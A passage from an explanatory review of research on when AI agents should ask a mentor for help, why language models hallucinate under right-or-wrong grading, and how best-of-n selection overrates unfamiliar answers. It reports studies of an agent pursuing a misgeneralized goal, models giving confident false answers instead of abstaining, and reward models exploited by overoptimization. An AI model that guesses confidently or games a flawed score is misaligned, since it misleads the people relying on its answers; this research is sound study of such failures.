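where ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the two states. This assumption, local generalization, is a relative of the similarity premise, but it compares two actions in one state instead of one action's reward in two states. It lets the agent copy the mentor's action from a nearby state without estimating any rewards.

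Local generalization alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues (2024) prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the states into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section gives no information about the next.

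Suppose there are 10,000 sections and L is 1. Then the wrong action never has more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. But over a million steps, an agent that asks only 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. If it guesses wrong in half of them, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most about 1 in 77,000.

Both papers therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known set that can't produce every possible pattern of answers. Technically, the set must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if the states arrive with enough randomness. The set of policies with a single cutoff, such as operating on every tumour above some size, meets this condition if the sizes vary randomly. The worst case in the proof requires a set that allows every combination of answers across the sections.

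### How distance triggers a request

In the 2025 paper, the agent follows these steps in each state:

1. A default learning algorithm, trained on some of the mentor's past answers, proposes an action.
2. The agent finds the nearest stored state in which the mentor took that same action.
3. If that state is farther away than a cutoff ε, or no such state exists, the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores it with the present state.
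4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

It also asks for help on a small random share of steps, which gives the default algorithm more answers to learn from. The cutoff is ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), where T is the number of steps in the run and n is the number of dimensions that describe a state.

Suppose a robot's state is a single number between 0 and 1, its two actions are "go" and "stop", and the run has 10,000 steps, which makes the cutoff 0.01. The robot is at 0.308. The nearest stored state in which the mentor stopped is 0.305, and the nearest in which the mentor went is 0.290. If the default algorithm proposes "go", the robot asks for help, because the nearest "go" state is 0.018 away, which is more than the cutoff. If it proposes "stop", the robot stops without asking, because the nearest "stop" state is only 0.003 away. A detector that ignored the mentor's actions would treat 0.308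 as familiar in both cases, because it would compare 0.308 only with the nearest stored state, 0.305.

If L is 1, stopping at 0.308 adds at most 0.003 to the risk of a catastrophe, even if the mentor would have gone. In general, an action the agent takes without asking can add at most Lε to that risk.

The total risk also depends on how often the default algorithm is wrong. Suppose the mentor follows one of eight known policies. An agent that hears the mentor's answer at every step can follow the majority of the policies it hasn't yet ruled out. Each mistake rules out at least half of them, so the agent makes at most three mistakes. An agent that hears the answer on one step in ten could make ten times as many. The table shows the paper's bounds for this case with L = 1. The figures for random requests are averages, and the others are upper limits.

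| Steps in the run | Random requests | Requests triggered by distance | Mistaken proposals | Risk added by each | Total added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 230 | 30 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| 100 million | 1 million | 20,300 | 300 | 0.0001 | 0.03 |

In the longer run, the default algorithm makes more mistakes, but the smaller cutoff makes each one so much less harmful that the total risk falls. The agent also asks for help less often, with the share of steps falling from about 12% to 1%.

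Plaut and colleagues also prove that the same agent earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. If it departs from the mentor's course once, it may end up in worse states and lose up to 1 unit of reward at every later step. The total loss is therefore at most the added risk multiplied by T + 1. In the longer run of the example, this limit is about 0.03 per step. They believe this is the first such guarantee for an agent that faces infinitely many states and can never start over.

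### What the guarantee requires

The number of requests rises steeply with the number of dimensions, because the agent needs stored answers close to every state it might meet. In a run of a million steps, the random requests alone take up 3% of the steps when one number describes the state, 53% when ten numbers do, and 99% when the state is a 784-pixel image of a digit. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are weak in high dimensions and suggest starting the agent with a set of examples.

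The guarantee compares the agent with its mentor, so it doesn't protect against the mentor's own mistakes. For any high-stakes application, the 2024 paper recommends a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggests that it may be better to abandon the application if no such mentor exists.

The agent also has to measure distances correctly. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across. The two probably carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a representation that placed them close together would violate local generalization. The theorem requires only that a suitable representation exists and that the agent can measure distances in it. They compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and building one remains an open problem.

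### The coin that the agent ignored

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested requests for help on an agent that had learned the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps past monsters and gets a reward of 10 if it reaches a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so running to the right worked as well as looking for the coin. In the test the coin could be anywhere, and the agent ran past it to the wall.

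The researchers let this agent ask a second agent, which had trained with the coin in random places, to choose its action for one step at a time. They ran each experiment on 1,000 levels. In five versions, the agent asked for help when it seemed unsure of its action, for example when its preferred action had a low probability. They set the thresholds using the training levels. An agent that asked whenever this probability was among the lowest 20% seen in training asked on about 20% of steps in the test. By this measure, the agent was about as confident in the new levels as in the old ones.

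All five versions collected the coin more often than the agent did without help, even when they asked rarely, and they did not differ significantly from each other. But they asked mostly at the far wall, after the agent had already missed the coin, and rarely when the agent reached the coin.

Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, a method that trains a network to map familiar inputs into as small a sphere as possible. A new input's distance from the centre measures how unusual it is. Deep SVDD did only slightly better than the five earlier versions when applied to the raw game image, but clearly better when applied to the agent's internal features. With those features, the agent asked for help throughout the level, though its requests had no apparent connection with the coin.

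None of these methods beat asking at random the same number of times. Random asking did significantly better than the five based on the agent's uncertainty, and about as well as Deep SVDD. The researchers suspect that random asking helped because some requests came early, while the second agent could still guide the first to the coin. If so, the improvement from asking for help shows that the helper was useful, but not that the agent could detect when it needed help.

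To find out how much better the timing could be, they trained two more programs on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask. Both did far better than all the other methods. The program that received the game image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received the agent's internal features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. It tended to ask near ledges, where the coin often was.

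The researchers conclude that the agent's features probably don't represent the coin. Training would not have required them to, since the agent could succeed by running right. The evidence is indirect, because a program that does well by asking for help near ledges may not need to look for the coin, even if the features represent it. A more direct test would be to train a simple classifier to detect the coin from the features.

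### Features that the representation leaves out

If the researchers are right, no distance measured in those features could have made the agent ask about the coin. Let φ(x) be the features the network computes from an image x, and suppose that x and x′ differ only in where the coin is. If the features leave out the coin, then φ(x) = φ(x′) and the distance between them is 0. Lowering the cutoff wouldn't help, because 0 is below any cutoff. Collecting more examples from the training levels wouldn't help either.

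This doesn't contradict the theorem of Plaut and colleagues, because the theorem doesn't apply to such an agent. The theorem assumes local generalization, which requires that when two images are at distance 0, the mentor's action for one is just as good for the other. If the mentor would jump up for the coin in x and run on in x′, and only the jump reaches the coin, no value of L satisfies this condition.

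The raw image does contain the coin, but the distance between images may still not reveal it. Suppose the image has 4,096 pixels and the coin changes 20 of them by 0.5. This moves the image a distance of √(20 × 0.5²), or about 2.2. A slightly different background that changes every pixel by 0.1 moves it √(4,096 × 0.1²) = 6.4. An agent that asks for help when the distance exceeds 5 would ask in response to the background but not the coin. Trinh and colleagues offer a similar explanation for Deep SVDD's weak results on raw images.

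*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), by the same four researchers, extended the comparison to 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and robot tasks. It tested 23 methods of deciding when to hand over control. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random again outperformed more sophisticated methods in several. Deep SVDD did significantly worse than simple measures of the agent's confidence in 10 of the 19.

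They also trained programs on the test environments to decide when to ask, as in CoinRun. In 15 of the 19 environments, programs that received the raw observation did better than those that received only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. These programs can learn from rewards in the test which details of an image matter. Deep SVDD doesn't learn from rewards, which may be why raw images helped it little in CoinRun.

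An agent normally can't train on the conditions it will face later, so Danesh and colleagues set the threshold for asking for help using a deliberately weak copy of the agent, trained on fewer tasks. They let the copy ask the full agent for help on the training tasks, then used for the real test the threshold that had worked best. A threshold chosen under the real test conditions did little better in most environments. This method requires a rough idea of how badly the agent will perform in the new conditions.

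### The cost of asking

These experiments apply a fixed penalty to each request or just count the requests. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several agents that share one person's attention, so that a question from one can delay an answer to another. Once an agent has finished all the work it can do alone, it should use the number of failed searches to decide whether to keep looking for missing information or ask the person. Giving agents more work they can do alone can lead them to ask sooner and increase the demand on the person.

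In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a weaker language model estimates its chance of success and hands the task to a stronger one if the expected gain outweighs a penalty for asking. Suppose a success scores 1, the stronger model succeeds 95% of the time and the penalty is 0.15. Handing over the task then scores 0.8 on average, so the weaker model should do so whenever its chance of success is below 0.8. If it estimates that chance at 0.9 when the true chance is 0.5, it attempts the task itself and scores 0.3 less on average than it would by handing it over. The method's guarantee depends on how accurate these estimates are, and the paper's simulations confirm that it fails when they are poor.

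*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language-model agents notice that they lack information. Each of its 300 software and database tasks has three to five necessary details removed or obscured, or contradictions added. The agents can ask questions, and a language model standing in for a person answers any that address one of these problems. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent completed in at least one of three attempts.

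| Model | Database tasks, all details given | Database tasks, agent must ask | Software tasks, all details given | Software tasks, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The benchmark is strict because an agent has to resolve every gap to complete a task, but the agents also missed many individual gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks and 35% in the software tasks, and GPT-5.4 resolved 23% and 27%.

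A distance cutoff would probably miss many of these gaps too. One task is to count quick pit stops, with no definition of how short a quick stop is. Only the missing definition is unusual, and the wording may closely resemble thousands of familiar requests. Many gaps also become apparent only after work begins. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved only 11% of the gaps when it could read a database task but not explore the database.

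The researchers also trained a smaller model, rewarding it for asking about real gaps in its instructions and penalizing it for irrelevant questions. It asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between software and database work. But every task in the benchmark contained gaps, so these results don't show whether the model would refrain from asking when its instructions were complete.

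## Language models on unfamiliar questions

A language model can safely reply "I don't know" even when it has nobody to ask, but models often guess instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

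### When guessing pays

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and "I don't know" also gets 0. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, answering earns on average

p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p

When wrong answers and abstentions both earn 0, answering scores higher on average than abstaining if the answer has any chance of being right. Even a random guess at a birthday, which is right about once in 365 times, has a higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never a model's best reply under such grading, whatever probabilities it assigns to each answer being right.

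Now suppose a wrong answer costs t points. The average score for answering becomes

p − (1 − p) · t = p(1 + t) − t

This is above 0 only if

p > t / (1 + t)

In the image task with an abstain option, the penalty for a wrong answer was 4, which gives a threshold of 4/5, so the oracle abstained when confidence was below 80%. The table shows the average score for answering at several penalties. Abstaining always scores 0.

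| Chance of being right | Wrong answer costs 0 | Costs 1 | Costs 3 | Costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Threshold for answering | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

Grading can also change which of two models looks better. Suppose both know the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One model abstains on those 40, while the other guesses and gets 10 of them right. If there is no penalty for mistakes, the guessing model scores 70 and the abstaining model scores 60. If the grading subtracts 1 point for each mistake, the guessing model's 30 mistakes lower its score to 40, while the abstaining model still scores 60.

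A test designer can also choose the threshold first. For a threshold of c, the penalty for a wrong answer must be c/(1 − c), which is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.) *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on a different scale. At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer scores 0.15, a wrong answer scores −0.85 and abstaining scores 0. The paper adds that such a rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its own chance of being right.

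### Benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to two stages of training. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work them out from other facts. They prove that if a model is well calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often things are true, its error rate on such facts will be roughly at least the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should be wrong on at least 20% of birthdays. The number of facts that appear once matters because it indicates how many never appeared at all.

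A model can avoid these errors by abstaining. This is why hallucinations are not inevitable, according to OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper for general readers. The second stage of training should teach the model to abstain, but developers compare their models on benchmarks that don't reward it. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper surveys, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate each reply from 1 to 10, and its rubric may still place "I don't know" below a fair reply that contains a falsehood.

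The researchers therefore want the main benchmarks to penalise mistakes and state the threshold in each question. They argue that extra tests for hallucination won't help much while a model that abstains still scores worse on all the other benchmarks.

The proof shows what a model that maximised its benchmark score would do, but showing that benchmarks made real models guess would require comparing models that developers had trained or selected under different grading. The paper reprints a graph in which GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy better before reinforcement learning than after. That fits the argument, but reinforcement learning could have changed the model's confidence for reasons unrelated to benchmarks.

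### Stating the penalty in the question

Researchers have since tested whether existing models respond to a stated scoring rule. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, presents the argument again and includes a case study of four leading models. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that the four models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 each scored lower than a program that always abstains.

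Moon tested smaller models in more detail, using 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made them abstain more, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. The explicit option to abstain changed the models' behavior far more than the penalty for a mistake, which had almost no effect.

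Individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model that follows the rule and has settled beliefs will never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. Without the extra line, some versions did this on as many as 40% of questions.

A model might fail this test because it can't judge its own chance of being right. To check this, Moon gave models a candidate answer, the probability that it was right and the scoring rule, then asked them whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. Misjudging their chance of being right therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least for models of this size.

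Larger models seem to use their confidence to decide when to abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o's confidence predicted when it would abstain about ten times as strongly as the difficulty of the question or the other factors tested. But a model that abstains on the questions it is least sure of can still abstain far too often or too rarely. Moon cites an experiment in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the stated threshold was only 10%.

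*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for a mistake without telling the models what confidence threshold it implied. According to Moon's summary, the models abstained about equally often at every penalty, and applying the right threshold to their stated confidence would have improved their scores. A designer could therefore apply the threshold to the model's stated confidence instead of letting the model decide whether to answer.

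This remedy also has to extrapolate. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, and used questions with known answers to fit a conversion from its response to a probability. At a threshold of 0.5, this method clearly beat the prompt with the extra line when Moon fitted and tested the conversion on the same dataset. At a threshold of 0.75, it did worse than that prompt when Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA.

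Kalai and colleagues mainly propose changing the scores that developers try to improve. None of these experiments tests that proposal, because they changed the instructions given to finished models. If existing models learned to guess because guessing was rewarded, one sentence about penalties in the instructions may not be enough to stop them.

### What unfamiliar examples teach

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) changed the training itself in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. (Katie Kang also led the image experiments on the return to the average.) They finetuned the pretrained model Llama 2 7B, training it further on examples of a particular task. The tasks were MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and TriviaQA, which asks for short answers.

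A finetuning example can be unfamiliar even if its wording is ordinary, because it may depend on a fact the pretrained model never learned. Kang and colleagues measured unfamiliarity on TriviaQA by showing the pretrained model a few sample questions, asking it the target question 12 times and counting the wrong answers. On MMLU, they measured how little probability the model gave to the right answer.

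They propose that finetuning affects familiar and unfamiliar examples differently. On familiar ones, the model already connects the question with its answer, so training can build on that. On unfamiliar ones it has no such connection, but it can still reduce its training loss by learning what kind of response usually goes with questions it doesn't know. The best response of this kind, which they call a "blind guess", is

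argmin over P of Σᵢ loss(P, sᵢ)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar finetuning examples, sᵢ is the target answer or reward for example i, and P is one response distribution shared by all of them. This is the optimal constant solution from the image experiments, except that it depends only on the unfamiliar examples.

The researchers tested the idea by changing what the unfamiliar examples taught and keeping the other details of training the same.

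| Type of training | What the unfamiliar examples taught | Result as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, MMLU | A, B, C and D equally often | Towards equal probabilities |
| Supervised, MMLU | B half the time, C half the time | Towards 50% B and 50% C |
| Supervised, TriviaQA | The true answers | More wrong answers |
| Supervised, TriviaQA | "I don't know" | More replies of "I don't know" |
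| Reinforcement learning, both tasks | 2 if right, −3 if wrong, −3 for abstaining | More random guesses |
| Reinforcement learning, both tasks | 2 if right, −3 if wrong, 0 for abstaining | More abstentions |
| Reward model, both tasks | Every answer is correct (reward 1) | Predicted reward towards 1 |
| Reward model, both tasks | Every answer is wrong (reward 0) | Predicted reward towards 0 |

Another TriviaQA experiment showed that it matters which questions get the "I don't know" labels. The researchers used the same number of labels but no longer reserved them for unfamiliar questions. The resulting model said "I don't know" about equally often whether or not it knew the answer. The number of labels therefore can't explain why the other model abstained on the right questions.

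These results also show how accurate training data can do harm. When a model is trained on the true answer to an unfamiliar question, it can't learn the fact well enough to answer similar questions. It learns instead to produce something with the form of an answer, such as a date when the question asks for a birthday.

The researchers report most of these results as graphs, which are better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size. The contrasts between designs are convincing because each pair used the same kind of test questions and gave opposite results. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account covers questions that are entirely unfamiliar, while many real questions are partly familiar. They also trained each model for one narrow task.

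### Why one reward function produced guesses

The two reward functions for reinforcement learning differ only in the reward for abstaining. In both, an answer that is right with probability p earns on average

2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

A random choice among four options earns 5 × 0.25 − 3 = −1.75 on average. That is better than −3 but worse than 0, so a model that knows nothing about a question should guess under the first function and abstain under the second.

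The first function is ordinary right-or-wrong grading on a different scale. Adding 3 to each reward and dividing by 5 turns 2, −3 and −3 into 1, 0 and 0. The same change turns the second function into 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.6 for abstaining, so the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 60%. The experiment supports one part of Kalai and colleagues' argument, because training a model on rewards equivalent to the usual benchmark scores made it guess when it didn't know the answer, and giving credit for abstaining made it abstain.

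### Later attempts on newer models

A model trained on a single reward function learns a single threshold, but users may want different ones, since a wrong answer does more harm in medicine than in a pub quiz. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) aims to train one model for all thresholds by stating the threshold in the prompt and using the matching penalty as the reward. It reviews earlier attempts that ran into difficulty. One group blamed its failure on noisy training, because the threshold kept changing across the whole range. Another argued that a single model lacks the capacity to suit every penalty.

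Moon trained OLMo 3 7B, a more recent open model than Llama 2, on examples in which the right decision depended on the stated threshold. The model did not consistently follow thresholds missing from the training examples, and it stopped abstaining when Moon added one line to the prompt. A version trained on four thresholds instead of two answered less often as the threshold rose, but still failed a test Moon had specified in advance. A model's fallback response seems to depend on the wording of the prompt as well as on how familiar the question is.

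Training can also make a model abstain too often. Moon cites work in which a model trained by reinforcement learning with an option to abstain ended up always abstaining. This could happen if the model is usually wrong at the start. If it is right 30% of the time, and gets 2 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, then answering every question gets it −1.5 on average. It may then learn to abstain on every question before it learns which ones it can answer.

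Later stages of training may also make a model more confident without making it more accurate. Across Moon's four open models, the gap between confidence and accuracy on multiple-choice questions grew by 9 percentage points from supervised finetuning to the next stage, which trains a model on comparisons of better and worse answers.

### Reward models on unfamiliar answers

Reinforcement learning on long answers, such as biographies, needs a score for every answer the model generates. Checking each one against reliable sources is slow and expensive, so developers use a reward model's estimate instead. This estimate has the usual extrapolation errors, as the last two rows of the table of training designs show. A reward model that has seen only correct answers to unfamiliar questions learns to give a high reward to any answer it can't check.

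Kang and colleagues argue that overestimating rewards does more harm here than underestimating them, as in offline reinforcement learning. Suppose each true statement in a biography scores 2 points and each false one −3, so a statement is worth including if it is more than 60% likely to be true. Including a statement with a 40% chance of being true loses 1 point on average. If the reward model puts that chance at 90%, it predicts a gain of 1.5 points, and training then encourages more statements of the same kind. An underestimate makes the language model leave out something true, which makes the biography less detailed but adds no falsehoods.

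Their remedy is to train the reward model on answers from the pretrained model it is built on. That model's answers about unfamiliar people are mostly wrong and so mostly get low rewards, and the reward model learns to give low rewards to anything unfamiliar. The researchers call it a conservative reward model. For comparison, they trained a standard one on answers from GPT-3.5, which can supply facts that Llama 2 7B can't. They scored both sets of answers with FActScore, a program that looks up the facts in a text and counts how many are true.

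| Share of statements that were true | Supervised finetuning only | Standard reward model | Conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Book and film plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

Language models trained with the two kinds of reward model produced about the same number of true statements, but those trained with the conservative kind produced far fewer false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, a puppet series, the model with only supervised finetuning invented a small yellow dog and its owner. After training with the conservative reward model, it described the series only as short films featuring puppets.

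Low rewards for unfamiliar answers may not explain the whole improvement. The conservative reward model was trained on Llama 2's own answers, the same kind it later scored, while the standard one was trained on another model's writing, and this difference may also have helped. Training a reward model on Llama 2 answers, but with high rewards for the unfamiliar ones, would separate the two explanations. FActScore also provided both the training labels and the final results, so any errors it makes could have made the method look better than it is.

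### Choosing the best of n answers

Developers can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a question, the reward model scores each, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. This is greedy choice among n actions, so the optimizer's curse gets worse as n grows. When all the answers are equally good, the average overestimate for the chosen answer rises from 1.54 standard deviations with ten answers to about 3 with 512.

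Real errors are probably larger on unusual answers, which makes matters worse because a larger sample contains more of them. Suppose half of a model's ordinary answers are right, and the reward model gives 1 to those and 0 to the wrong ones. One answer in 100 is of an unusual kind that is always wrong but gets a score of 2. The system then returns a right answer only if the sample contains at least one right answer and no unusual ones, which has a probability of

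0.99ⁿ · (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

The chance that the highest-scoring answer is right is about 50% with one answer to choose from and 92% with eight, but it falls to 53% with 64 and below 1% with 512. Adding answers helps at first because a right one is more likely to be among them, but after a while it mostly raises the chance of including a wrong one that the reward model overrates.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed a similar rise and fall in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the answers and a small reward model scored them. Accuracy reached 79.3% at the best sample size and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers.

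### Subtracting a penalty for unfamiliarity

Yu and colleagues lower the score of each answer according to how unfamiliar it looks. They take the idea from curiosity in reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for reaching situations where its predictions are poor. Best-of-n sampling gets no feedback on the answer it returns, so they turn this reward into a penalty.

Write x for the question and y for an answer. The method works as follows:

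1. Take the numbers that one of the reward model's internal layers computes for x and y. Call this list T(x,y).
2. Train a second network, P, to predict T(x,y) on typical answers by minimising the squared error.
3. For each new answer, calculate the adjusted score

r̂(x,y) − λ · ‖P(x,y) − T(x,y)‖²

4. Return the answer with the highest adjusted score.

The second network should predict well on answers like those in its training data and badly on others, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar answer. The method doesn't change the reward model and needs no new correctness labels, unlike the conservative reward models of Kang and colleagues.

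The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the experiments, λ = 1 meant using the penalty alone, which implies a weighted mixture of (1 − λ) times the reward and λ times the penalty, both put on a common scale. Suppose one answer has a reward of 2 and a penalty of 2.5, and another has a reward of 1 and a penalty of −0.5, which means it is more typical than average. With λ = 0.2, the first answer wins by 1.1 to 0.9. With λ = 0.8, the second wins by 0.6 to −1.6. (The appendix gives the value used as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another, but only 0.8 is consistent with the main results.)

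The researchers trained the second network only on answers to GSM8K questions. They then tested the method on other GSM8K questions, harder math problems from MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the accuracy at the best sample size, followed by accuracy with 512 answers.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
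| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combination did best and lost little accuracy as the sample grew. On the two harder sets, the penalty alone did better than the combination. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model's scores become unreliable on problems much harder than those it was trained on. The penalty then has no useful estimate to correct, and the system does best by choosing the most typical answer without using the estimated reward.

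Part of the benefit seems to come from formatting. The instructions asked for the final number after a particular symbol, and some long answers that the reward model scored highly left this out. Such answers are unusual, so the penalty lowers their scores. The researchers say that on easier problems most answers contain the right number but some don't follow the format, and the penalty filters these out. Comparing the penalty with a simple check for the symbol would show how much the penalty contributes beyond enforcing the format.

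### Doubts about prediction error

Prediction error measures unfamiliarity only if the second network fails on unfamiliar answers, and a network that predicts well may not fail on them. Yu and colleagues found that their larger designs predicted the reward model's features much better, with a training error of 0.127 compared with 0.242 to 0.281 for simpler designs. But the larger designs were slightly worse at choosing answers, with accuracies of 78.4% and 80.2% for 512 samples, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the simpler ones. The researchers attribute this to the network becoming so good at prediction that it also succeeds on unfamiliar answers. A designer therefore has to find by experiment how much the network should be able to learn.

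The choice of features to predict also matters. Random network distillation, the older method that inspired this one, uses a network with random weights as the target. A random target never raised the best accuracy on GSM8K above that of the reward model alone. With 512 answers, it raised accuracy from 71.2% to 74.9%, while predicting the reward model's features raised it to 81.0%. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether prediction error can keep an agent close to its data. Yu and colleagues cite one negative result and two positive ones, and suggest that their own method works because it uses features from a pretrained model.

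Like CQL's penalty on rare actions, this one can count against good choices. It penalizes a correct solution by an unusual method as much as an equally unusual mistake, and it barely penalizes a familiar kind of mistake.

The paper's theorem assumes that this difficulty doesn't arise. It represents each answer as a normally distributed list of numbers and the true reward as a weighted sum of those numbers. The reward model can be wrong only in directions that the training data don't cover, and those directions don't affect the true reward. Under these conditions, ignoring the uncovered directions loses no information about the true reward, and the penalised choice provably beats ordinary best-of-n sampling. The researchers describe the setting as simplified and not meant to be realistic.

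The researchers expect the method to carry over to safety tasks, but they tested it only on reasoning problems, where every question has a right answer and the system always returns an answer. If one of the candidates were "I don't know", the penalty might lower its score, because such a reply would be rare among the answers to school mathematics problems that trained the second network. A designer could give "I don't know" a fixed score and have the system return it whenever no other candidate's adjusted score was higher. To choose that score, the designer would need to know how often answers with a given adjusted score are right, including on unfamiliar questions.
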